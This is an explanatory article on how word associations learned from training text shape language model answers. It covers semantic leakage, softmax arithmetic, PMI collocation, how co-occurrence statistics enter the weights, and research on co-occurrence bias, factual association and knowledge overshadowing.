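# How prompt wording steers language models through associations learned from training text

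## Next-word prediction, collocations and the ways a prompt word can act

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some opening words, called the prompt, it calculates which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It learned what is likely from a very large body of writing, including which words tend to appear together. These associations help it write fluent sentences and produce facts, but they can also change answers to which they are irrelevant. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 13B-chat the prompt "He likes pandas. His favorite food is", and the model continued with "bamboo". When they replaced "pandas" with "mice", it continued with "cheese".

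A model told that a man likes pandas may answer that he eats bamboo, although liking an animal is no reason to eat what it eats. Gonen and colleagues call it semantic leakage when a word's meaning carries over into a part of the answer to which it is irrelevant. They concede that people disagree about whether this is surprising. The model's answer is partly defensible, because writers who mention pandas and then food probably mention bamboo more often than other writers do. "Bamboo" is therefore a reasonable guess about how the text continues, even though it is a silly conclusion about the man's tastes. The model has to use the same mechanism to predict text and to draw conclusions about the man.

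The pair also needs a baseline, called a control prompt, which is the same text without the word under test. If the model wrote "bamboo" after "His favorite food is" alone, the mention of pandas would not explain its answer.

### From scores to words

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step turns them into probabilities that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

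probability of a token = e^(its logit) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before the conversion to probabilities, so a value below 1 favours the most likely tokens more strongly, while a value above 1 gives less likely tokens more of a chance. By convention, temperature 0 means always taking the token with the highest logit. Because the draw is random at any other setting, a single answer is weak evidence, and Gonen and colleagues ran their prompts ten times where they could, at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

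Suppose a prompt word raises one token's logit by d and leaves all the others unchanged. The token's odds are the probability that it comes next divided by the probability that it does not. Let a be the token's original logit and S the sum of e^(logit) over all the other tokens. The denominators of the two probabilities cancel, so the odds are e^a / S. Raising a by d changes the odds to e^(a+d) / S, which is e^d times the old odds.

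A small case, with invented logits and a vocabulary of three tokens, shows what this means at temperature 1 when d is 3:

| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 2.0 | 57.4% | 2.0 | 23.1% |
| sushi | 1.5 | 34.8% | 1.5 | 14.0% |
| bamboo | 0.0 | 7.8% | 3.0 | 62.9% |

The odds of "bamboo" rise from about 0.084 to about 1.69, a factor of e^3, or roughly 20. "Pizza" and "sushi" both become less probable although their logits are unchanged, and the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. At temperature 0.5, the same increase in the logit of "bamboo" would multiply its odds by e^6, or about 400.

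If d were only 1, "bamboo" would rise from 7.8% to 18.6%, but at temperature 0 the model would still print "pizza". An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a word had no effect. Even a small effect can change the answer when the top two tokens have nearly equal logits.

This arithmetic applies both to a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token, and to an instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. A base model's logits reflect how text in the training corpus continues. Further training shifts them toward replies that the developer wants. Llama 2 13B-chat is instruction-tuned, so either stage of training may have contributed to "bamboo" being at the top of its list.

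### Collocation and how to measure it

Linguists were interested in which words go together long before language models existed. Firth (1957) wrote the best-known line on the subject, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. His example was "ass", which in English often appears with "you silly" and "don't be such an". He called such habitual company collocation, and described it as an order of "mutual expectancy" rather than just words standing side by side. For example, the word "cows" leads a reader to expect "milk", but "tigresses" does not. Firth disliked the piling-up of trivialities for statistical treatment.

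Psychologists had found that people recognise "butter" faster after "bread" than after "nurse". To learn which words people associate, they asked a few thousand subjects to write down what came to mind after each of 200 words. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, instead estimated associations from millions of words of news agency text. The simplest measure is co-occurrence, the number of times two words appear in the same stretch of text, but it misleads on its own because common words occur near almost any word. In a corpus of 15 million words, "a" came shortly before "doctors" 41 times, while "doctors" came shortly before "nurses" 30 times.

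The remedy is to compare the count with what chance would produce. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

P(x) and P(y) are each word's share of the corpus, and P(x, y) is the pair's share. If the words occurred independently, P(x, y) would equal P(x)P(y) and the PMI would be 0. Each additional point doubles the pair's frequency relative to chance. "Doctors" and "nurses" score 10.7, while "a" and "doctors" score 0.95. A collocation in the statistical sense is a combination with a clearly positive score. Church and Hanks found that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting. They scored "set off" at about 6.2, which means it occurs more than 64 times as often as expected by chance.

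In the textbook example, English speakers say "strong tea" but not "powerful tea", although the adjectives are close in meaning. The counts below are invented, with values chosen so that the logarithms are whole numbers. They assume a corpus of one billion words in which "tea" occurs 160,000 times.

| Pair | Count of the adjective | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found | Found / expected | PMI |
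|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong tea | 200,000 | 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 7 |
| powerful tea | 100,000 | 16 | 8 | 0.5 | −1 |

The expected number for "strong tea" is 200,000 × 160,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 32. The two adjectives divide in a similar way in real press text. Lancaster University summarises a 1991 study by Church and others in which "strong" appeared with "currents", "believer" and "supporter", and "powerful" with "tool", "symbol" and "weapon".

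PMI is related to the logits because the ratio inside its logarithm equals the probability of y given x divided by the overall probability of y. In the invented corpus, "tea" makes up 0.016% of all words but about 2% of the words that follow "strong", which is 128 times as much. A model that had learned only this statistic would multiply the odds of "tea" by about 130 on reading "strong". This would raise the logit of "tea" by nearly 5 if the other logits stayed the same. A real model responds to the whole prompt, and PMI describes only the corpus, not what happens inside the model.

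The measure also has faults as a description. Two words that each occur once in a billion words score almost 30 if they occur side by side, which is why Church and Hanks ignored pairs that they had seen five times or fewer. A pair that never occurs has no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Church and Hanks also point out that the measure doesn't capture the similarity between "picture" and "photograph", because words of similar meaning need not appear near each other.

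### Four ways a prompt word can act

A prompt word can do more than call up associated words. It can supply information that the answer needs. In "What do pandas eat?", the word "pandas" should lead the model to produce "bamboo". A word can also make its own repetition more likely, because a token becomes more probable merely by appearing in the prompt, an effect called contextual entrainment. Finally, a word can signal the kind of text or task. A heading such as "Ingredients" makes "grams" and "teaspoons" likely before the prompt has named any dish. Gonen and colleagues used such a signal when they put "Complete the sentence:" before their prompts to GPT models. The phrase contains nothing about food or animals, but the models did the task better with it.

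One prompt word can act in several of these ways at once. Given "He likes ants. His favorite food is", OpenAI's GPT-4o answered with ant-covered chocolate. The answer repeats the ants from the prompt and adds chocolate, which is associated with them because chocolate-covered ants are a familiar novelty food. A charitable reader could also take "likes ants" to mean that he likes eating them, which would make the word relevant and the answer a fair inference.

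The finished answer shows only the combined effect of the pushes on each token. Suppose, in the three-token case above, that "bamboo" received a push of 1.5 from each of two sources. Either push alone would multiply its odds by about 4.5 and leave "pizza" as the most likely token. Together they multiply the odds by about 20 and change the answer, so the change can't be attributed to either one alone. Contributions inside a real model may not simply add.

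Deleting a prompt word, as a control prompt does, measures its whole effect, while replacing it helps distinguish the routes by which it acts. If an experimenter substitutes an unrelated word and that word appears in the answer, the model is repeating the word regardless of its meaning. If a near-synonym has the same effect as the original, repetition of the exact token cannot explain that effect. These tests never separate the routes perfectly, because near-synonyms such as "strong" and "powerful" have different collocations.

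### Tracing an effect to the training text

Prompt experiments can show that a word changed an answer. Where the model got the association is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer using correlations with corpus counts, statistical adjustment, and models trained on text they control.

Correlation is the easiest method to apply. Researchers count how often words or pairs of words occur in the training corpus and check whether the model's behaviour follows the counts. Razeghi and others (2022) did this for arithmetic and found that GPT-like models were better at simple problems whose numbers were frequent in the data. The method can cover thousands of items in a model of any size, provided that the developer has released the corpus. But Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, object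 that such findings don't establish the cause. In their corpus of Wikipedia and books, "Paris" and "France" appear together in 31,535 sentences, many of which presumably say or imply that Paris is the French capital. A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" may be relying on what those sentences say or only on how often the two names appear together. Because the count rises with both, a correlation can't show which one the model is using.

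Statistical adjustment tries to separate the two without training a new model. The trouble comes from confounders, which are factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Elazar and colleagues drew a diagram of everything they thought affected the training text and the model's answers, and read off from it which confounders to hold fixed. The calculation compares cases that are alike in the confounder Z and averages over its values:

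P(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The "do" means that Y's probability is for a case where someone sets X by intervention, rather than just observing it. In one test, X was whether a candidate answer was the one that appeared most often with the subject, Y was whether the model gave that answer, and Z was the co-occurrence count, grouped into five bands. For the web browser Safari, the most frequent co-occurring answer was "Apple", with 269 shared sentences, and the comparison was the runner-up, "Google", with 256. The test also included prompts that changed the relation, such as "Safari was sold to", so that a model could not score merely by having learned who makes the browser.

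For BERT-base, an older model that fills in a missing word, being the most frequent companion raised a candidate's chance of being the model's answer by 18.54 percentage points on average. This is decent evidence that BERT was using co-occurrence as a shortcut, but it assumes that the diagram leaves out no confounder, an assumption Elazar and colleagues call strong and untestable. For instance, the top companion might also appear in clearer or more varied sentences than the runner-up. The researchers left it to future work to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the result.

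Training on controlled text removes much of this doubt, since the experimenter decides the counts. Wei and others did this in 2021 for subject-verb agreement, training several models on versions of the data in which they had set how often particular words appeared. If two models differ only in the text they learned from, and their answers differ reliably, the text is the cause. The difference must be reliable because models trained on identical text still vary with their random starting values. Elazar and colleagues checked their result on 25 copies of BERT-base that differed only in these starting values and in the order of the data.

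Retraining is expensive, and Elazar and colleagues judged it highly impractical for pretrained models with large corpora. Controlled experiments therefore tend to use small models or narrow questions, and the size of the effects they find may not carry over to a large commercial system. Editing a corpus can also change more than the experimenter intends. Deleting every sentence that contains "strong tea" lowers one co-occurrence count, but it also removes whatever else a model would have learned about tea from those sentences, unless the experimenter adds equivalent sentences back.

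## How co-occurrence in training text becomes model weights

After training, a model no longer has access to its corpus and keeps only its weights, the numbers it uses to compute logits. During training, the model predicts each next token of a text. The training program then calculates the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is near 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it rises as the probability falls.

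The program then computes the gradient, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, scaled by the learning rate, η. At the logits, the gradient pushes the correct token's logit up by 1 minus its probability and every other token's logit down by that token's probability. For example, an untrained model with a vocabulary of eight words gives each word a probability of 1/8. If "bamboo" follows "fresh" in the text, the push is +7/8 on "bamboo" and −1/8 on each of the other seven words. These pushes add up over the corpus, so words that often follow "fresh" end up with larger weights than words that rarely do.

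### Three maps in the early weights

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) calculated how the first training steps change a transformer, the dominant type of network in language models. In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current position. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token counts, value weights determine what it contributes, and output weights turn the result into logits. The exact gradients are too complicated to solve, so the researchers kept the largest term of each and proved limits on the error. These terms are built from three maps of corpus statistics.

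Four sentences are enough to work out the maps by hand:

- pandas eat fresh bamboo
- pandas eat green bamboo
- mice eat fresh cheese
- mice eat old cheese

This corpus has eight distinct words. The model must predict the next word three times in each sentence, which makes 12 predictions in all.

The bigram map records which word directly follows which:

B(x, y) = share of predictions where x is the current word and y comes next − (share where x is the current word) / (vocabulary size)

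"Fresh" is the current word in 2 of the 12 predictions, and "bamboo" follows it once. B(fresh, bamboo) is therefore 1/12 − (2/12)/8, or 0.0625, and B(fresh, cheese) is the same. "Pandas" and "bamboo" are never adjacent, so B(pandas, bamboo) is −0.021. If all weights start at zero, the first training step sets the output weights to η times B and leaves the other weights at zero. PMI corrects for how common the second word is, but B subtracts the same amount for every second word, so it favours common ones.

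The interchangeability map records which words follow the same words:

I(y, z) = sum over x of B(x, y) × B(x, z)

This example omits the subtracted part of B to keep the numbers simple. "Bamboo" and "cheese" each follow "fresh" once, so together they score 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/144. "Bamboo" follows both "fresh" and "green", so it scores 2/144 with itself. It scores 0 with "eat". Interchangeable words need not have similar meanings. Im and colleagues computed the map for TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and the words most strongly linked to "happy" included "excited" but also "sad", "scared" and "angry".

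The context map reaches further back and records which words appear anywhere earlier in the text:

C(y, x) = average over all predictions of (share of the words so far that are x, counted as 0 unless y comes next) − a constant for x

"Bamboo" comes next in 2 of the 12 predictions, and both times "pandas" is one of the three preceding words. Before the subtraction, "bamboo" therefore gets 2/12 × 1/3 = 1/18, while "cheese" gets 0 because it never comes after "pandas". In TinyStories, this map linked "fish" to "pond", "lake" and "boat".

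The value weights start to change at the second step, when they become approximately η² times a product of the context and bigram maps. Combined with the output weights, they let an earlier word x affect the logit of y in proportion to

sum over words w of C(w, x) × I(w, y)

An earlier word therefore supports the words that tend to come after it, and also words interchangeable with them. After "pandas eat fresh", the bigram map gives "bamboo" and "cheese" the same score. "Eat" and "fresh" also support both equally through the context map, but "pandas" puts "bamboo" ahead by 1/18 × (2/144 − 1/144), or about 0.0004, which the learning rate scales down. The model has begun to link "pandas" with "bamboo", though the two words never appeared next to each other. At the third step, the attention weights also begin to change, so that the model attends more to earlier words that help predict the next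 one.

The proof assumes a simplified transformer that has attention layers but lacks the feed-forward layers of real models. Each word in the vocabulary has its own dimension. The weights start at or near zero, and each update uses the whole corpus at a constant learning rate. The setting is otherwise realistic, since the text is natural and all the weights train together. But the guarantee covers only a short period of training. For three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem's formula allows just five updates. Experiments are needed to test whether the maps still describe the weights after that.

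Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model with those settings on TinyStories. They compared its weights with the predicted ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity stayed above 0.998 through 100 passes over the data, or about 3,200 updates. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. A loss of 8.00 is equivalent to guessing evenly among all 3,000 words in the vocabulary, and 5.35 to guessing evenly among about 210, so the model was still poor at predicting text.

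They also removed the predicted component from one set of weights at a time. Removing it from the output weights raised the loss to 8.29, worse than giving every word equal probability. Removing it from a single layer's value weights raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53, but removing it from a layer's attention weights barely changed it. At this stage the model depended mainly on which word follows which.

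The test on a realistic model, Pythia-1.4B, was less direct because its 1.4 billion weights cannot be read as word-to-word scores. Im and colleagues instead fed the model single tokens and compared the correlations between its internal representations with those the theory predicts. They could do this at different stages of training because the model's developers have published its intermediate training states. The match was very strong early in training, except for attention in the first layer, and then weakened gradually, starting with the earlier layers. Im and colleagues interpret this as a move towards richer knowledge, although a falling similarity score does not show what replaced the associations.

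### From single words to longer sequences

The bigram map is a simple n-gram statistic, meaning it is based on counts of sequences of n words. A bigram model predicts the next word from the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. A unigram model uses no context, only how common each word is.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared n-gram counts from each model's training corpus with the predictions of 1,418 saved training states, from models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The test words came from sentences absent from the training data. The models' predictions first correlated most strongly with word frequency, then with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell.

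The measures overlap, since common words also appear in common sequences. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression with word frequency, 5-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. In the first phase of training, the effects of frequency and similarity grew sharply. In the second, the effect of frequency fell while that of 5-grams rose, and in the third the changes slowed. Similarity in meaning had an effect throughout, even after the regression accounted for the other two measures. A model can therefore favour a word related in meaning to the prompt even when no short sequence in the corpus links the two.

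The phases appeared in transformers, in Mamba (a state-space model), and in RWKV (a modern recurrent network). After the first 80 training steps, the predictions of the three architectures correlated at 0.93 or higher when they trained on the same text. But the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million weights and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so it is still unclear whether large models of these types develop in the same way. Larger transformers moved further away from short sequences and relied more on long ones. The effect of size on timing was less consistent, since larger Pythia models usually entered the phases earlier, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later.

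At the peak of the frequency effect, the three measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words. The share then fell, most in the largest models, but after the earliest training steps it was never below half. It is easy to read too much into these figures, because anything that predicts English well will largely agree with 5-gram counts, which also describe English. Michaelov and colleagues also found that models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts alone would suggest, and took this as a bias towards frequent words. However, counts of rare sequences are noisy, and a good predictor would also use word frequency to correct for this.

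### Simple rules that match a model's top prediction

In an earlier study of individual predictions, *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) built rules that look up the recent context in the training data. Each rule keeps some of the last few tokens, drops others, and replaces the rest with wildcards. Given "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows that exact phrase. Another counts what follows "the", any word, and then "dog", which makes sense if the dog's tiredness barely affects what comes next.

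For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the two had the same top token. The table shows how often the top tokens matched for a model with 160 million weights on unseen TinyStories text. The fallback rule in the last column always uses the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training data, up to the limit.

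| Most tokens of context a rule may use | Best rule for each prediction | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 42.5%* at two tokens |
| 3 | 54.3% | 48.7% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 78.0% | 56.7% |

\* With one token of context, the fallback rule agreed 30.0% of the time, the same as the best rule.

With a slightly different measure of closeness, the best rules agreed with the transformer in 79% of cases. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

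Nguyen says this describes the predictions but doesn't explain them. He chose each rule after seeing what the transformer had predicted, so the rules alone can't be used to tell in advance which one will apply. The fallback rule can be applied without seeing the prediction, but it matched only 56.7% of the predictions. Much of the agreement therefore depends on choosing the right rule for each context, and the study doesn't establish how a transformer does anything equivalent. A match also doesn't show that the model computes the rule, since two different methods can both predict "play" after "Roxy loved to".

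### Co-occurrence and factual association

A model may link "Paris" with "France" because it has learned a fact, or only because the two words often appear together. To separate these explanations, Zhang, Li and Wu tried to teach models facts and mere co-occurrence separately (*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, 2024). They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a small set of texts.

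One set of texts, called Narrative, stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. The other, called Referencing, assigned a colour to each of several cities and then identified the country's capital by its colour, such as green. The capital appeared with the country no more often than the other cities did, so a model could not find it by co-occurrence alone.

After training on Narrative text, the models strongly preferred the correct city to a random one. But they gave it almost the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Models trained on Referencing text distinguished the two. The accuracies below are for Meta's LLaMA 3 8B:

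| Question type | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed: which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Indirect: which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The 70-billion-weight version did no better on two-step questions after Narrative training, scoring 35.0%, but Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it differently, training only a small set of added weights.

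The experiment shows that a model can answer a direct question perfectly and still be unable to use the fact elsewhere. It is less clear whether removing co-occurrence caused the improvement, because the referencing passages could have helped in other ways. They require the reader to connect a country to a city through a colour, which gives the model practice in two-step questions. They also name the city before the country, which may help with reversed questions.

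To find where the models stored what they had learned, Zhang and colleagues restored the original weights layer by layer and checked which skills disappeared. After Narrative training, answering direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After Referencing training, both skills depended on the lowest third. The researchers concluded that co-occurrence statistics are stored mostly in the middle layers and factual associations in the lower ones.

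Their training remedy, active forgetting, follows from this. They fine-tuned a model on ordinary text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their original weights, and trained it again on the same text. They reasoned that learning the co-occurrence lowers the loss so quickly that little error remains for learning the fact, and that the reset brings the error back. For LLaMA 3 8B, two-step accuracy on the invented facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. On questions that combine facts recently added to Wikipedia, it rose from 61.3% to 66.2%. Rewriting the Wikipedia facts as Referencing passages worked better, at 74.6%, but someone must first identify the facts and write the passages, whereas active forgetting needs only the original text.

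One of Zhang and colleagues' own results weakens the claim about layers. Training only the lowest third of the layers gave no consistent improvement, and they suggest that the model then learned the co-occurrence statistics in those layers. If so, lower layers can also hold these statistics, even though they usually end up in the middle layers.

Later experiments provide indirect evidence about the layer claim. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on biomedical and academic facts. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered at most about 18% of the questions that required combining two of them. The researchers then copied a model's internal representation of the subject from one layer into another. With the best choice of layers, this raised accuracy on the combined questions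 by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2, including from 12.4% to 50.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B on biomedical facts. Since copying adds no new information, the fact must already have been present in a usable form. Dai and colleagues propose that models often store new facts in early or very late layers, and that these facts fail to reach the middle layers, where multi-step reasoning takes place. Training models to align the middle-layer representation with a later one also nearly doubled accuracy on the combined questions for Qwen2.5.

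The two accounts don't flatly contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues identified the layers whose changed weights mattered, while Dai and colleagues identified where a usable representation appears during the computation. But they suggest different causes of failure. Zhang's account suggests that the model has learned the wrong kind of association, and Dai's that it has learned the fact but can't make it available where the computation needs it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports Dai's account, since further training of only the upper layers on single facts substantially improved two-step answers that had previously failed. *CaKE* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that having a fact in one group of layers is enough. A model may look up the second fact of a chain in later layers, so an edit confined to earlier ones can leave the old answer in place.

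The evidence for the behavioural difference is stronger than the evidence for the location. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models learned facts from repeated statements and then learned further facts. When a model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact, the statement of that fact still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. A model can therefore still assign a sentence a higher probability because of training after it has stopped using that sentence to answer questions.

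### Do models go beyond word statistics?

One objection to this account is that current models do far more than reproduce word statistics. Nguyen agrees, noting that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics takes a conceptual grasp of language that literal matches with the training text can't supply. The other results also support the objection. Pythia's weights drifted away from the three maps as training continued. In the study by Michaelov and colleagues, the largest models became harder to predict from simple statistics during the same phase in which they pulled ahead on standard benchmarks. A model also answered 92.5% of two-step questions about invented countries, which it could not have done by looking up the answers in a table of word sequences.

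The objection rules out the view that a model is only such a table, but the statistics may still affect its answers. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) tested this in *Lexical Popularity* on four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They scored each test question by how often its seven-token sequences occurred in the model's training data. The models did better on questions with more common sequences, by up to 20% on a test of everyday physical knowledge but only marginally on grammar tests. When the researchers replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which were usually rarer, accuracy fell by 16.25% to 27.5% of its original level on three tests that require knowledge of the world or of a longer passage, and by less on grammar tests.

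Some of that fall may be due to awkward wording, since dictionary synonyms often fit badly in a particular sentence and awkward questions are harder for people too. Ruzzetti and colleagues had another language model check a sample, and it judged that 94.67% of the pairs had the same meaning, but sentences with the same meaning can still differ in how natural they sound. The models are also small by current standards. Still, the contrast with grammar suggests that reliance on familiar wording varies with the task. A model may have learned a general rule for subject-verb agreement and still depend on common phrases to answer questions about how objects behave.

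## Facts recalled by association

To complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a language model has to find a city that is associated with Obama and fits the word "born". Geva and others described in 2023 how this usually works. The early layers build a representation of the subject that contains many of its attributes. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers then extract one attribute. The rest of the prompt should make that attribute "Honolulu". But Chicago, where Obama began his political career, is also a city and appears with his name very often, so the model answers "Chicago" if the words "was born in" have too little influence.

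Researchers call this co-occurrence bias, meaning a preference for a word that often appears with the subject over the correct answer. It is easy to overlook because that word is often correct, as "France" is for "Paris". Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that has never read where the physicist Enrico Fermi was born can reasonably infer Rome from his Italian name. The bias is a fault when the training text contained the answer but the model still gives the word that appears more often with the subject.

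### Counting companions in the Pile

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, illustrate the bias with hypothetical counts. In their example, "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times and with "Ottawa" 19 times, so a model that relies on these counts names Toronto as the capital.

For the real counts, Kang and Choi used four open models: three versions of GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. All four were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources. The facts came from LAMA, a test set that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital, Ottawa. A template turns each fact into a sentence for the model to complete. For each subject and candidate answer, Kang and Choi counted the documents in the Pile that contained both. This takes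 less computation than counting only pairs that appear within a few words of each other, but it includes pairs at opposite ends of a long document.

They first tested how many facts the counts alone could identify, without a model. For each relation, they restricted the candidates to the answers that occur in the data set for that relation, and picked the one that appeared most often with the subject. This rule gave the right answer for about 60% of the facts, as many as GPT-J got right under the same restriction, although the rule used only the subject and the list of candidates. A score of 60% on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the questions. As with Paris and France, however, the match doesn't show that GPT-J applies the same rule.

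The models' accuracy fell as the correct answer became rarer in documents about the subject. Fine-tuning on 70% of the facts raised accuracy overall but did not remove this pattern, and neither did using a larger model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, although rarity was measured in the Pile, which is only a stand-in for their training text. The fine-tuned models did worse on rare facts even among those they had just been trained on.

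Some of GPT-J's mistakes look just like the Canadian example. The numbers in brackets are the counts shared with the subject.

| Fact asked for | GPT-J's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Tim Mitchell | London (246) | Detroit (19) |
| Country of origin of *La Promesse* | France (3,420) | Belgium (87) |
| Place of Yutaka Abe's death | Tokyo (43) | Kyoto (14) |
| Owner of Bell Labs | Google (5,167) | Nokia (1,744) |

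The wrong answer had a higher count than the correct one in 38% of GPT-J's failures. Kang and Choi also grouped the failures by how often the correct answer appeared in documents about the subject. The wrong answer had the higher count in 15% of failures where the correct answer appeared in at least half of those documents but not all, and in 95% of failures in the group where the correct answer was rarest.

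Part of that rise is arithmetic, because when the correct answer almost never appears with the subject, nearly any wrong answer that does will have a higher count. A better baseline would be how often a randomly chosen wrong candidate has the higher count. The strength of the association is better evidence of the bias. In the rarest group, GPT-J's wrong answers had an average probability of 0.26 given the subject, estimated from the Pile, compared with 0.01 for the correct answers. The wrong answers varied widely around this average, but many often appeared with the subject. However, in 62% of all failures, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject no more often than the correct answer did, so the bias can't be the main explanation for its errors.

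As a remedy, Kang and Choi tried debiased fine-tuning, removing the 10%, 30% or 50% of training facts with the strongest association between subject and object. For comparison, they removed the same number at random. Removing more facts considerably lowered accuracy on common facts and raised it only a little on rare ones. With half the facts removed, the debiased model learned more of the rare training facts and fewer of the common ones than the randomly filtered model. On facts held back for testing, the two models were almost equally accurate, so the debiased model had memorised some additional rare facts but had not learned to rely less on co-occurrence.

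### A causal effect, with assumptions

These results are correlations. The comparison by Elazar and colleagues described earlier is better evidence of a cause. For BERT-base, being the answer that appears most often with the subject, rather than the second most often, had an effect of 18.54 percentage points. They used the same method on two other shortcuts and found smaller effects. Having seen the exact sentence in training had an effect of 2.95 points, and choosing the answer that appears most often with the question's wording, whatever the subject, had an effect of 12.42 points.

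The frequent companion had a similar effect in BERT-large (19.81 points) and a slightly smaller one in four sizes of ALBERT, a more compact related model (14 to 17 points). But when Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, another related model, on the same text, the effect was only 5.83 points, while the effect of the question's wording rose to 16.62. Models trained on the same corpus can therefore learn quite different shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because RoBERTa's training lacks a task about pairs of sentences.

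The effect also varied by relation. Averaged over 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, it was about 58 points for manufacturers and for capitals, but 2 for places of birth and almost zero for occupations.

Two controls make the result more credible. An imaginary model that always gives the correct answer scored only 0.23 points, though it would have shown a large effect if the method confused knowledge with co-occurrence. Models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, all scored within half a point of zero.

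The controls can't rule out every other explanation. The method treats counts between 101 and 1,000 as equal, so it may match a top companion that has 900 shared sentences with a runner-up that has 110, and any of the extra sentences could state the fact. Prompts that change the relation should help, but a model that knew the fact and handled "not" badly would complete "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" without using any counts. The invented-country experiment described earlier found this insensitivity to "not" in much newer models.

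Co-occurrence probably influenced BERT's answers, but the size of the effect is less certain. Elazar and colleagues interpret 18.54 as the percentage of BERT-base's predictions based on the top companion. But the number is a difference between two averages, so it can't show what any particular prediction was based on.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can make such errors even if every statement in its training text is true. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. (They are a different team from Zhang, Li and Wu, who invented the country.) If "Happy New Year" is far more common in training than "Happy Groundhog Day", a model may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They call this knowledge overshadowing, which means that a common statement suppresses a rarer one with similar wording, and the word that distinguishes the two loses its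 effect.

They measure the error as a ratio:

R = (rate of giving the popular answer to the rare prompt) / (rate of giving the popular answer to the popular prompt)

If a model correctly completes "Happy New" 90% of the time and completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 36% of the time, R is 0.4. Three quantities predict it:

- Relative popularity, P, is the number of popular statements in the training data divided by the number of rare ones.
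- Relative length, L, is the number of tokens in the whole rare prompt divided by the number in the part that distinguishes it from the popular one.
- Model size, S, is the number of weights.

To set these quantities exactly, the researchers trained models on artificial statements made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied one quantity at a time and found that R rose in proportion to its logarithm:

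R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β, γ, P_c, L_c and S_c come from fitting the formulas to the results. Each formula applies while the other two quantities stay fixed.

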